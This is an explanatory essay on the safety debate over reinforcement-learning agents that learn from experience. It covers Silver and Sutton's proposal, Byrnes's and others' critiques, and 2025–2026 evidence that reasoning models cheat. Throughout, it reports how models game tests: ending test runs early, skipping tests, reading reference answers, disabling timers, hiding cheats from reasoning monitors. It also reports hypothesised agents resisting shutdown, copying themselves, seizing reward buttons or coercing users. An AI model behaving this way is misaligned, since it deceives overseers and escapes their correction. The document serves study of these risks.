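# Safety worries about AI agents that learn from experience

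## What Silver and Sutton propose, and why they think it can be made safe

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. RL agents have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and StarCraft II. Some have also found ways to score well that their designers never intended, and much early writing on AI safety asked what would happen if a far more capable agent did the same outside a game.

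That question got less attention for a few years because language models learn mostly by imitating human text. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for a return to trial and error in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predicted that AI systems will come to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measured results in the world. Silver led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, is a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. Critics replied that training for results is what made the older agents cheat. The two sides disagree about whether developers can train such cheating away and whether it can develop into lasting goals.

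### The old worry about reward, and why imitation seemed to ease it

The designer of an RL agent decides what earns points, and the agent learns how to earn them. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers expected it to learn to race, but it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for getting a high score in a way the designers did not want.

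Even careful scoring rules fail, because people are bad at listing everything they want. Most people, if asked what a self-driving car should do, would say it should avoid collisions. But a car that optimises for that alone drives very slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick.

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is right. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues studied agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same score throughout training, so the score did not distinguish between them. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. A better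 scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behaviour, but the coin agent needed more varied training levels.

A language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict human text. Nothing in this stage, called pretraining, rewards the model for affecting the world. If asked how to raise a shop's sales, it will produce roughly the plan a person would write, which would not include burning down a rival shop, even if nobody had forbidden it. Developers then usually add RL from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and RL trains the model to give answers that the second network predicts people will like. This method has its own kind of reward hacking, such as flattery, but it starts with a model that already writes much as people do, and raters can mark down bizarre answers when they see them.

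So the old worry looked less pressing as long as models learned mostly by imitation. Since late 2024, they have relied on imitation less. Developers now build reasoning models, which are language models trained by RL to think at length in text before they answer or act. Much of that training is outcome-based RL, which scores only the result, such as a passed test or a correct answer, and not how the model reached it. The scoring happens in an RL environment, which consists of a training task and the software that scores attempts at it. Reasoning models sometimes cheat in these environments. But they are still language models with RL added, and Silver and Sutton want to go much further.

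### What the "era of experience" would change

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation can reproduce human abilities but probably cannot exceed them in mathematics, coding and science, the fields that matter most to them. They say AI developers have used up most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that the data does not contain theorems nobody has proved yet. They therefore want agents to learn from their own interactions with their environment, because that data improves as the agent improves.

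Sutton has long held this preference. The Decoder, a technology news site, traces it to his short 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson", that the biggest advances in AI have come from machines that learn with a great deal of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AlphaProof shows how far a system can get beyond its human data by learning from experience, but it is a poor guide to safety because a proof checker is about as hard to fool as any source of reward could be. Silver and Sutton are aware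 that open-ended problems are different. In their history of the field, earlier RL agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but never managed to do the same with open-ended ones, which is why the field turned to human data.

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would differ from today's chatbots in four ways. First, they would have long, continuous streams of experience, whereas a chatbot typically carries little over from one conversation to the next. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices, for example, could follow sleep and diet for months, and could accept worse results for a week if that led to a better year. Second, besides holding conversations, they would act directly in the world by running code, steering a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.

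Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from grounded rewards, which come from events in the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide levels for a climate agent, or tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. Silver and Sutton contrast these rewards with what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, for example by judging a cake from its recipe. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the rater underestimates.

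Finally, the agents would reason in their own ways. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. They add that a system that imitates human thinking inherits human mistakes. If it had been trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. As a remedy, they propose a world model, a learned component that predicts the consequences of each possible action. A health agent could use one to compare recommending a gym with recommending a podcast, by predicting the user's later heart rate and sleep and what the user will say.

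### Who sets the goal

The agent also needs a goal, and Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could serve as rewards, including profit, likes, exam results, energy consumption and pleasure or pain. In 2021, they and their colleagues argued that maximising even one simple reward in a rich environment might be enough to produce general intelligence. But Silver and Sutton accept that an agent that maximises one fixed reward does not seem like something a user can steer. They outline one solution and say there may be others.

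The sketch has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment, and puts out a single number, the reward. The agent learns to make that number large. At the upper level, the user says from time to time how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Mathematicians call such an arrangement bi-level optimisation. In symbols, with $\phi$ for the adjustable settings of the reward network, $R_\phi$ for the total reward it pays out, $\pi$ for the agent's way of choosing actions and $F$ for the user's feedback:

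$$\max_{\phi} F(\pi_\phi), \quad \text{where } \pi_\phi \text{ is the } \pi \text{ that maximises } R_\phi$$

Silver and Sutton's own illustration is a user who asks an assistant to "improve my fitness", for whom the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, so the one below is invented, with three weights standing in for the many settings of a real network. Let $H$ be resting heart rate in beats per minute, $S$ hours of sleep and $N$ daily steps:

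$$R = w_H\,\frac{70-H}{10} + w_S\,\frac{S-6}{2} + w_N\,\frac{N}{10{,}000}$$

Suppose the weights start at 0.5 for heart rate, 0.1 for sleep and 0.4 for steps. The agent tries two regimes over several weeks, one punishing and one moderate, and the user rates each.

| Regime | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | User's rating | Reward, first weights | Reward, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
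| Punishing | 60 | 5 hours | 20,000 | 2 out of 10 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 64 | 8 hours | 10,000 | 8 out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With the first weights, the punishing regime scores higher, and the agent learns to get the user out of bed at five for a long walk. The user is exhausted and gives it 2 out of 10. The reward now ranks the regimes in the opposite order from the user, so the upper level changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Sleep then counts for more, the moderate regime scores higher, and the agent changes its advice. The user has supplied two ratings, while the wearable device has supplied thousands of readings. This is what Silver and Sutton want, a little human data directing a great deal of learning that needs no human.

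The same formula shows a weakness in the scheme. On Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out to Silver that an agent told to minimise resting heart rate could bring it to zero. Under the first weights above, a user with no pulse, no sleep and no steps scores 3.2, far more than either regime. Silver answered that human input belongs at the upper level, where a person can report discomfort and the mix of signals can change. That works for a user who is getting steadily more tired, but not for a harm that happens all at once or that the user fails to notice.

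In a footnote, Silver and Sutton remark that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective, with the adjustable reward as a tool for reaching it. This raises a further difficulty, because the agent's real target is then a good rating. A good rating and a healthy user usually go together, but an agent whose world model predicts what the user will say can also look for ways to influence the rating directly. This is the central point of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's objection to the proposal.

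### The safety case

Silver and Sutton write that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks" and that a safe transition needs more research. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own over months gives people fewer chances to step in, so it requires more trust. Misuse of such an agent could also do more damage. And a system that has moved away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. This last problem is more serious than they suggest, because developers can now read the text in which a reasoning model thinks, and they could no longer do so if an agent found a more efficient medium than language.

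They weigh these risks against some possible benefits, the first of which is adaptation. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changing world, whereas an agent that keeps learning could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic. More importantly, it could recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change course. An agent could plausibly learn to recognise distress, but whether it then acts to relieve that distress depends on the reward, so this benefit depends on the two-level scheme working. The ability to work around obstacles also carries a risk, since an obstacle can be a restriction that somebody put there on purpose as well as a faulty part.

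Their central claim is that developers can often correct a bad reward step by step. They discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into paperclips. They argue that an adjustable reward function would respond to signs of human concern well before that point, and compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. Silver gave a stronger version on the podcast, describing a system whose overall goal would be to support human well-being and which would choose a different combination of signals to optimise as soon as paperclips began to cause distress. He thought such a system might even be safer than today's AI, though he also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

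The scheme in the essay measures only reported satisfaction, which is not the same as well-being. The comparison with human goal-setting is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a manager who revises a bonus scheme can usually count on staff to accept the change, and has other means of control if they don't. Silver and Sutton do not discuss whether an agent that is doing well under its present reward would accept a change to it, which is one of the main points in dispute. They do say that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

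The remaining benefit Silver and Sutton suggest is that physical experiments take time, which may act as a natural brake on AI systems that improve themselves. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. This seems right for medicine, but the argument is much weaker for work done inside a computer. AlphaProof, their own example, generated a hundred million proofs without waiting for physical experiments. Where the brake does apply, it slows the user's correction of the agent's reward as well as the agent's learning. If consequences take years to appear, so does the user's complaint, and the agent keeps optimising the wrong reward in the meantime.

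### What the two have said and done since

Sutton's public remarks on safety are mostly about whether people should be afraid at all. In a 2023 talk he argued that humanity should prepare for a succession from people to AI and should not fear it. In September 2025, after the essay appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and continue past the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Most of the critics would consider that outcome the catastrophe they are worried about. An argument about whether experiential agents are safe can therefore go wrong at the start if one side is asking how people keep control and the other does not think they will.

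Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. One of the six hires, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, and Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate part of its own research. Slow physical experiments limit this kind of self-improvement least.

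Most of the public information about the company's approach to safety comes from its investors, who have an interest in presenting it favorably. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* describes hard questioning of Silver on governance and quotes him saying that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) includes a passage on building safely that praises the care Silver has taken throughout his career but names no specific safeguard.

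The investors are more specific about the method, which differs from the essay's. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post for the venture firm Sequoia, describe a system with no pretraining and no human data, which learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". AlphaProof, by contrast, started from a hundred thousand human proofs. A purpose-built world also need not run at the speed of the real one, so the natural brake may not apply during training.

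Huang and Lin point to Go as evidence that human data limits a system. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, reached a rating above 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the version that was first trained on human games. But the rules of Go define winning, so removing human examples doesn't change a Go program's goal. A fitness assistant built the same way would have to learn from its user's ratings alone that exhaustion is bad for people.

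## Why critics expect agents trained on reward to turn against people

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of agents that learn from reward, answered Silver and Sutton's essay in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which argues that their plan for steering such agents would fail. He thinks it would produce an agent that cooperates with people only as long as cooperation benefits it, and then betrays them. Like Silver and Sutton, he expects the most powerful future systems to resemble MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, more than a language model.

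### How an agent could game the fitness reward

Byrnes uses the essay's own example of an assistant whose user wants to get fitter. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If only real steps count, it can force the user to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. It can also drug the user to raise their measured sleep.

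The invented fitness formula in the previous section shows how much such tricks could raise the reward. With the adjusted weights, the moderate regime scored 0.88. If heart rate and sleep stay the same but the shaken tracker records 100,000 steps, the reward rises to 2.68. If the user notices and the upper level cuts the weight on steps to zero, an agent that drugs the user into sleeping 16 hours a night gets 2.5 from sleep alone.

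This is roughly why Byrnes thinks the second level of feedback does not help. He pictures it as a small learning system inside the reward function. The system sets perhaps 100 weights on quantities such as body mass index or company profit, depending on whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. If every setting of those weights rewards something dangerous, the system has no safe setting to choose. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Putting the user's rating into the reward does not help either, because the agent can fake the rating or extort it from the user.

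Byrnes invites Silver to write down a reward function and promises to find the exploit, but he doesn't prove that every setting is dangerous. The challenge is fair, since the essay contains no formula. However, a real reward network could express far more than a weighted sum, and a user can mark the agent down the first time it tries to use the paint shaker. A commenter under the post similarly argued that while the agent is still forming its values, it is too weak to force anyone to do anything, so attempts at coercion would earn it bad feedback.

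Byrnes replied with an analogy to chess. A chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but a good one later discovers that sacrificing the queen can help. A capable agent would likewise reconsider coercion once it started to work. The analogy fits Silver and Sutton's agents in that they never stop learning. But a chess program can try millions of sacrifices without consequences, while a fitness agent would have to discover coercion inside its world model or through real attempts that people could see.

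Developers could also stop adjusting an agent's desires before it finds such tricks. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes concludes that this would replace one danger with another. The agent's desires would depend on what it happened to learn first, and nobody could be sure how it would apply them as its understanding of the world changed.

### Why correction might stop working

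Reward hacking is an old problem, and RL researchers have built impressive agents anyway. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. OpenAI could have fixed its CoastRunners boat by giving it points for reaching waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working for a while.

Byrnes thinks correction fails once an agent plans well enough to see it coming. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down or edit it will look for a plan that survives the interruption. It might hide that anything is wrong while it gathers resources and copies itself to other computers. Silver and Sutton leave open whether an agent doing well under its present reward would accept a new one. Byrnes thinks that by default it would not.

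He finds a milder case of the same thing in people. In the kind of agent he has in mind, a learned component called the value function judges a plan before the agent acts, and the reward arrives only afterwards. Many people likewise refuse an addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because their learned values count against it. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function. That makes sense for the person, but an agent that edits its reward function is a serious problem for the programmer who wrote it. If the agent plans to copy itself elsewhere, a low reward afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

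On this view, good behaviour so far is little reassurance. Byrnes expects the agents to become more impressive and more profitable until they become dangerous. They might show warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt at concealment, but he thinks developers would train those away too and congratulate themselves. This makes his prediction hard to test in advance, because he expects to see good behaviour whether or not the agents will later become dangerous.

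Another commenter suggested Silver might reply that the essay's scheme is insufficient, but that developers will have time to improve it before agents can do irreversible harm. Byrnes answered that nobody knows the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. So the disagreement is partly about whether developers will find a safe reward before they build an agent that can plan around its programmers.

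Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X the day after the post appeared. They disagree about more than the technical scheme. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that the essay itself reasons confidently about future AIs from their algorithms. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton also argued in 2023 that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two choices: build superintelligence as fast as possible, or ban it forever under a world dictatorship. Byrnes would add a third, working out how to build machines that care about people.

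### Why imitation is different

Today's language models mostly seem friendly, and Byrnes accepts this as evidence about them, but he denies that it is evidence about the agents Silver and Sutton want. Pretraining makes a model more likely to write "a" in contexts where the next letter of the training text is "a". The model learns in this way to do what it observes people doing, and it picks up human habits along with human skills.

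An RL agent learns from watching people in a different way. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, and would queue only if they wanted some. Most people also feel an urge to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives. This urge depends on how they feel about the other person, so someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, but avoid it if a person they despise does. Without such drives, an agent could understand people very well and use that knowledge against them, as a hunter uses knowledge of animals.

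Reasoning models lie somewhere between these cases. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses how likely a model is to produce a difficult mathematical proof at different stages of training. An untrained network might produce it with a probability of $10^{-50}$, a pretrained model 0.1% of the time, the same model 1% of the time after RL from human feedback, and 30% after outcome-based RL. On these figures, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and all the RL doubles it about 8 times. He therefore thinks of RL in language models as favouring some existing habits over others.

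Those last few doublings still worry him, because outcome-based RL selects for success by any means. He suggests that developers are making models more competent but somewhat less trustworthy. Better RL environments would reduce this loss of trustworthiness, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. His evidence in June 2025 was partly theoretical and partly reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors, which is thin support for a claim about hidden motives.

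People are the most obvious counterexample, since Byrnes believes that human brains also learn from reward, yet most people are not ruthless. He accepts that his side needs to explain this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, from December 2025, he proposes that the brain's reward function includes what he calls Approval Reward, which plays a large part in social life, morality and self-image. He concludes that a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody yet knows how to write one. His position is therefore less absolute than his tone suggests, and he complains that Silver and Sutton have not looked hard enough for such a function.

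### Either limited or dangerous

Byrnes put the argument in its most general form in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). An AI that can run an innovative company for years, or invent a new field of science, cannot be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it uses what he calls consequentialism, searching for actions that will bring about the future it prefers. Such a search does not rule out an effective action just because people would find it abhorrent. It also turns mild goals into harsh ones. For example, an agent penalized for lying loses reward only when somebody notices the lie, so it learns to avoid getting caught.

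He concludes from this that language models have two possible futures. If they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human data, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead. If developers do get language models that far, it will be by giving them the full power of goal pursuit, which will also make them ruthless.

A commenter objected that a language model trained with RL might learn to pursue goals that are still human-like, because it started from human text. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute whatever they had learned from people.

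The box example gives good reason to think that results must decide which ideas survive, but less reason to think that they must also decide what the models care about. Human scientists also select ideas by results and have not become ruthless, although Byrnes would attribute this to innate drives that the selection cannot remove. The same commenter noted that developers keep increasing the share of RL in training, which weakens Byrnes's claim that nearly all the ability comes from imitation. As language models achieve more things that no person has, it matters more whether human-like goals survive RL.

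### Whether commercial pressure will solve it

The best objection in the comments on the April 2025 post is that reward hacking is bad for business as well as for safety. An AI that does research and hacks its reward will write papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes tests but doesn't work. A company that wants superhuman ability would have to solve reward hacking first, and the tools it developed might also keep the AI safe. The commenter added that past RL successes such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, came in games where cheating was hardly possible, so they don't show that RL can do as well where cheating is possible.

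Byrnes answers with the example of a reward button. He imagines giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make money. He will press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the account, but only after waiting a year and checking for lawbreaking or other "funny business". The AI gets no reward for work that merely looks good. This requires an AI that can learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes thinks developers will have to solve that problem anyway to reach human-level AI.

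The commenter replied that human grading is slow and expensive and removes most of the value of automation. Byrnes disagreed. He argued that the person only judges the outcome, and people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He is right that grading can be cheap where success is easy to recognise, but he doesn't really address the fact that waiting a year for each reward would severely limit training.

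Byrnes acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent can seize the button or threaten the person who presses it. He compares the arrangement to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug, and thinks strong security would only delay that outcome. He also thinks the arrangement would fail for research on AI safety, where experts have disagreed for years and can be persuaded by a wrong argument. The commenter was more hopeful, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

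Commercial pressure should reduce cheating that customers eventually notice. It does much less to prevent cheating that nobody notices, or to stop an agent that behaves well only until it can seize control of its reward button. Byrnes expected visible cheating to be easy to fix. In April 2025, he called the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a minor problem that companies would correct "in the very near future without any new ideas".

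### Persistence without the intended goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion without relying on a particular kind of agent. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask what an AI would need in order to cure ageing. It would have to work out what it didn't know, design experiments and keep going when they failed. Companies want AIs that solve problems like this, so training will favour persistence whether or not anyone asks for it.

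Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI gave it a capture-the-flag test, a security exercise that involves breaking into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One of the target machines had failed to start because of a setup mistake. Instead of stopping, o1 found a way around the fault that OpenAI had not planned for, and got the text. They stress that OpenAI had trained the model to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

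The incident supports the claim about persistence, but it doesn't show a model with aims of its own, because o1 was pursuing the goal that the testers had set. To argue that AIs could develop such aims, Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them separate desires for hot meals, sharp axes and attractive mates. Those desires served reproduction well enough until people became clever enough to invent birth control. An AI's drives could likewise earn high scores in training and later lead it to act in ways its makers didn't intend.

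Byrnes thinks the comparison with evolution makes the problem look somewhat harder than it is. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he explains that evolution could only shape innate drives, which then shaped behaviour over a lifetime, whereas programmers will write the reward function themselves. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky about present language models. By Byrnes's account, Yudkowsky often compares a language model to an actress behind a mask, meaning that its friendly text is weak evidence about what produced it. Byrnes replies that people can predict something and then decide separately what to do, but a pretrained model's prediction is its output. He finds it implausible that the friendliness of today's models is mostly pretence.

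An AI with strange drives may not cause disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such an AI to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange drives could be reliable enough too, but it calls relying on this with smarter-than-human AIs "extremely dangerous".

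### Proposals to avoid open-ended reward

Some researchers who share the worry would rather not train such agents at all. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, published in late 2024, Nadav Brandes urged developers not to use RL to make models more capable. He would still allow software that calls a language model many times, and RL from human feedback, which he thinks mostly changes how a model uses the abilities it already has. He argues that training a model only to imitate human text does little to push it beyond human ability or toward planning ahead, and that people can read such a model's reasoning. Once developers reward the final answer, the reasoning text only has to help the model reach that answer, and it may stop reflecting how the model got there.

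This would make AI less capable, which Brandes accepts because he doesn't think society is ready for superhuman AI. Commenters doubted that anyone else would accept it, and one put the chance that developers would stop at about zero. Another argued that, at the same level of ability, a smaller model trained with RL to reason at length in readable text is safer than a larger one that does more of its reasoning internally. Brandes replied that the first priority is to avoid reaching a dangerous level of ability by either route.

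Google DeepMind's MONA method (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") keeps RL but shortens its horizon. The agent's reward for each step depends on that step and on an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, not on how things turn out. The agent therefore gains nothing from a step that only helps it carry out a trick several steps later. Byrnes notes that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind treat effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver presents them as an attraction. An overseer who rates a step in advance is making what Silver and Sutton call a human prejudgement, which their essay argues against. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting for the same reason. He thinks, with regret, that truly general AI will probably need long-term goals.

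Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, would remove goals from the AI model. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues trust imitation less than Brandes does, because a model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They propose a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training corrects inconsistencies in its beliefs and never uses the effects of its answers on the world. The system could predict that a lie would work without having a goal that the lie would serve. Where a task needs an agent, developers would write that part as separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor would screen its actions.

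Bengio and colleagues offer two semi-formal arguments for this design, one for the accuracy of its predictions and one for the safety of using them. Both depend on how closely a trained network can approximate ideal probabilities. The design also gives up learning from the consequences of its own actions, which Silver and Sutton regard as the way for AI to surpass human knowledge. A laboratory could still run experiments and feed in the results, but the separate code would have to choose the experiments. The more autonomy users want, the more that code must do, and the predictor then has to evaluate plans unlike anything in its data.

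## How often models trained on results cheat, and whether it can be fixed

Most developers have kept training language models on results, so there is now much evidence of how often these models cheat. By December 2026, some of the newest models rarely cheated on ordinary tasks, while others cheated more often than not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to look for the answers to a test. This evidence all comes from language models with RL added, not from the agents Silver and Sutton describe.

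### What testers found in 2025

The problem showed up early in coding, where software can score an answer automatically. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI's most advanced model at the time cheated during training. The model had to add features to programs so that all the tests passed. It found one trick that ended the program before all the tests had run and another that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks worked almost everywhere, and training reinforced them until they affected nearly every environment. The rate of cheating fell steeply once the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them.

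Other tricks worked only on particular tasks. When the tests were weak, the model wrote empty placeholders instead of working code, and in some environments it decoded leftover files that contained the reference solution. The researchers caught much of the cheating by having an older model, GPT-4o, read the new model's written reasoning. This monitor caught 95% of the uses of the two widespread tricks, compared with 60% when it was given only the model's actions.

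Baker and colleagues tried penalising a less advanced model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This worked well at first, but with more training the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Cheating also continues after training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software and research tasks and over 43 times as often on another. On one task it cheated every time. The second set let the model read the scoring software, which may explain part of the difference, though its tasks were also harder. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

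METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. Apparently o3 could recognise what the user wanted, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no way to do so, but it cheated anyway. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real consequences, though METR acknowledges that it may have treated some tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. People who tried METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

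Anthropic had the same trouble with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to write code that handled only the cases in the tests. A commenter under the 2026 essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recalled that this model and o3 were both exceptionally prone to cheating at the same time. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it did not detect the tendency until late in training.

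Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton's interviewer, doubted that RL is worse than pretraining in this respect. His doubt is reasonable, since human text contains many examples of people cheating on tests and a model could learn to imitate them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers the most direct evidence against it. The paper tests four open models before and after RL for reasoning, in eight settings. In one setting, the file describing the task is empty and the scorer checks only the format of the answer, so a model can score well by making something up.

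In all four pairs, the model cheated 32% to 170% more after RL. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the heavy use of coding tasks in training. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat. The comparison also doesn't isolate pretraining, since some of the earlier models had already had other training. Even so, the increase is hard to explain if RL encourages cheating no more than earlier training does.

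### Why a few faulty tasks are enough

Training can favour cheating even when nobody wants it to. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 100 tasks, and 10 of them have faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. A model that never cheats and solves 80% of the 90 sound tasks scores 72. A model that does equally well on those and also cheats on the 10 faulty ones scores 82, so outcome-based RL favours it. The sound tasks don't discourage cheating, because both models score the same on them.

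If the developer repairs nine of the ten faulty tasks, the honest model scores 79.2 and the cheating model 80.2, so the advantage from cheating falls from ten points to one. How much that one point matters depends on how often the model happens to find the remaining cheat, and on what else its training rewards.

The developer could leave the tasks alone and punish cheating instead. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of crude cheats but only 20% of subtle ones, and a cheat that it catches loses a point instead of gaining one. On the original 100 tasks, the results are:

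| Model | Sound tasks | Faulty tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Cheats crudely | 72 | −8 | 64 |
| Cheats subtly | 72 | +6 | 78 |

Training now discourages crude cheating but still favours subtle cheating. METR therefore recommended using monitors to find faults in the scoring software and fixing them, instead of punishing the model. It also warned that if blatant cheating stopped, testers would have to look harder before concluding that models had stopped cheating.

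Ten faulty tasks in a hundred is plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic paused changes to its RL environments for about a month to overhaul them. During that time, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Not all of these would have rewarded cheating, so the share that did may have been smaller. But Anthropic acknowledges that its checks miss some flawed environments.

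### Cheating rates in 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its cybersecurity tests, which require a model to break into a simulated system and find hidden text. Every model it checked tried to break the rules at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

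AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. That is encouraging, because developers can change them. Less encouragingly, the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when AISI asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Baker and colleagues' 95% detection rate may therefore not hold for later models.

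Instructions reduce cheating more than METR's results suggested, at least in cybersecurity. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three prompts. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved a cheat, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's own software.

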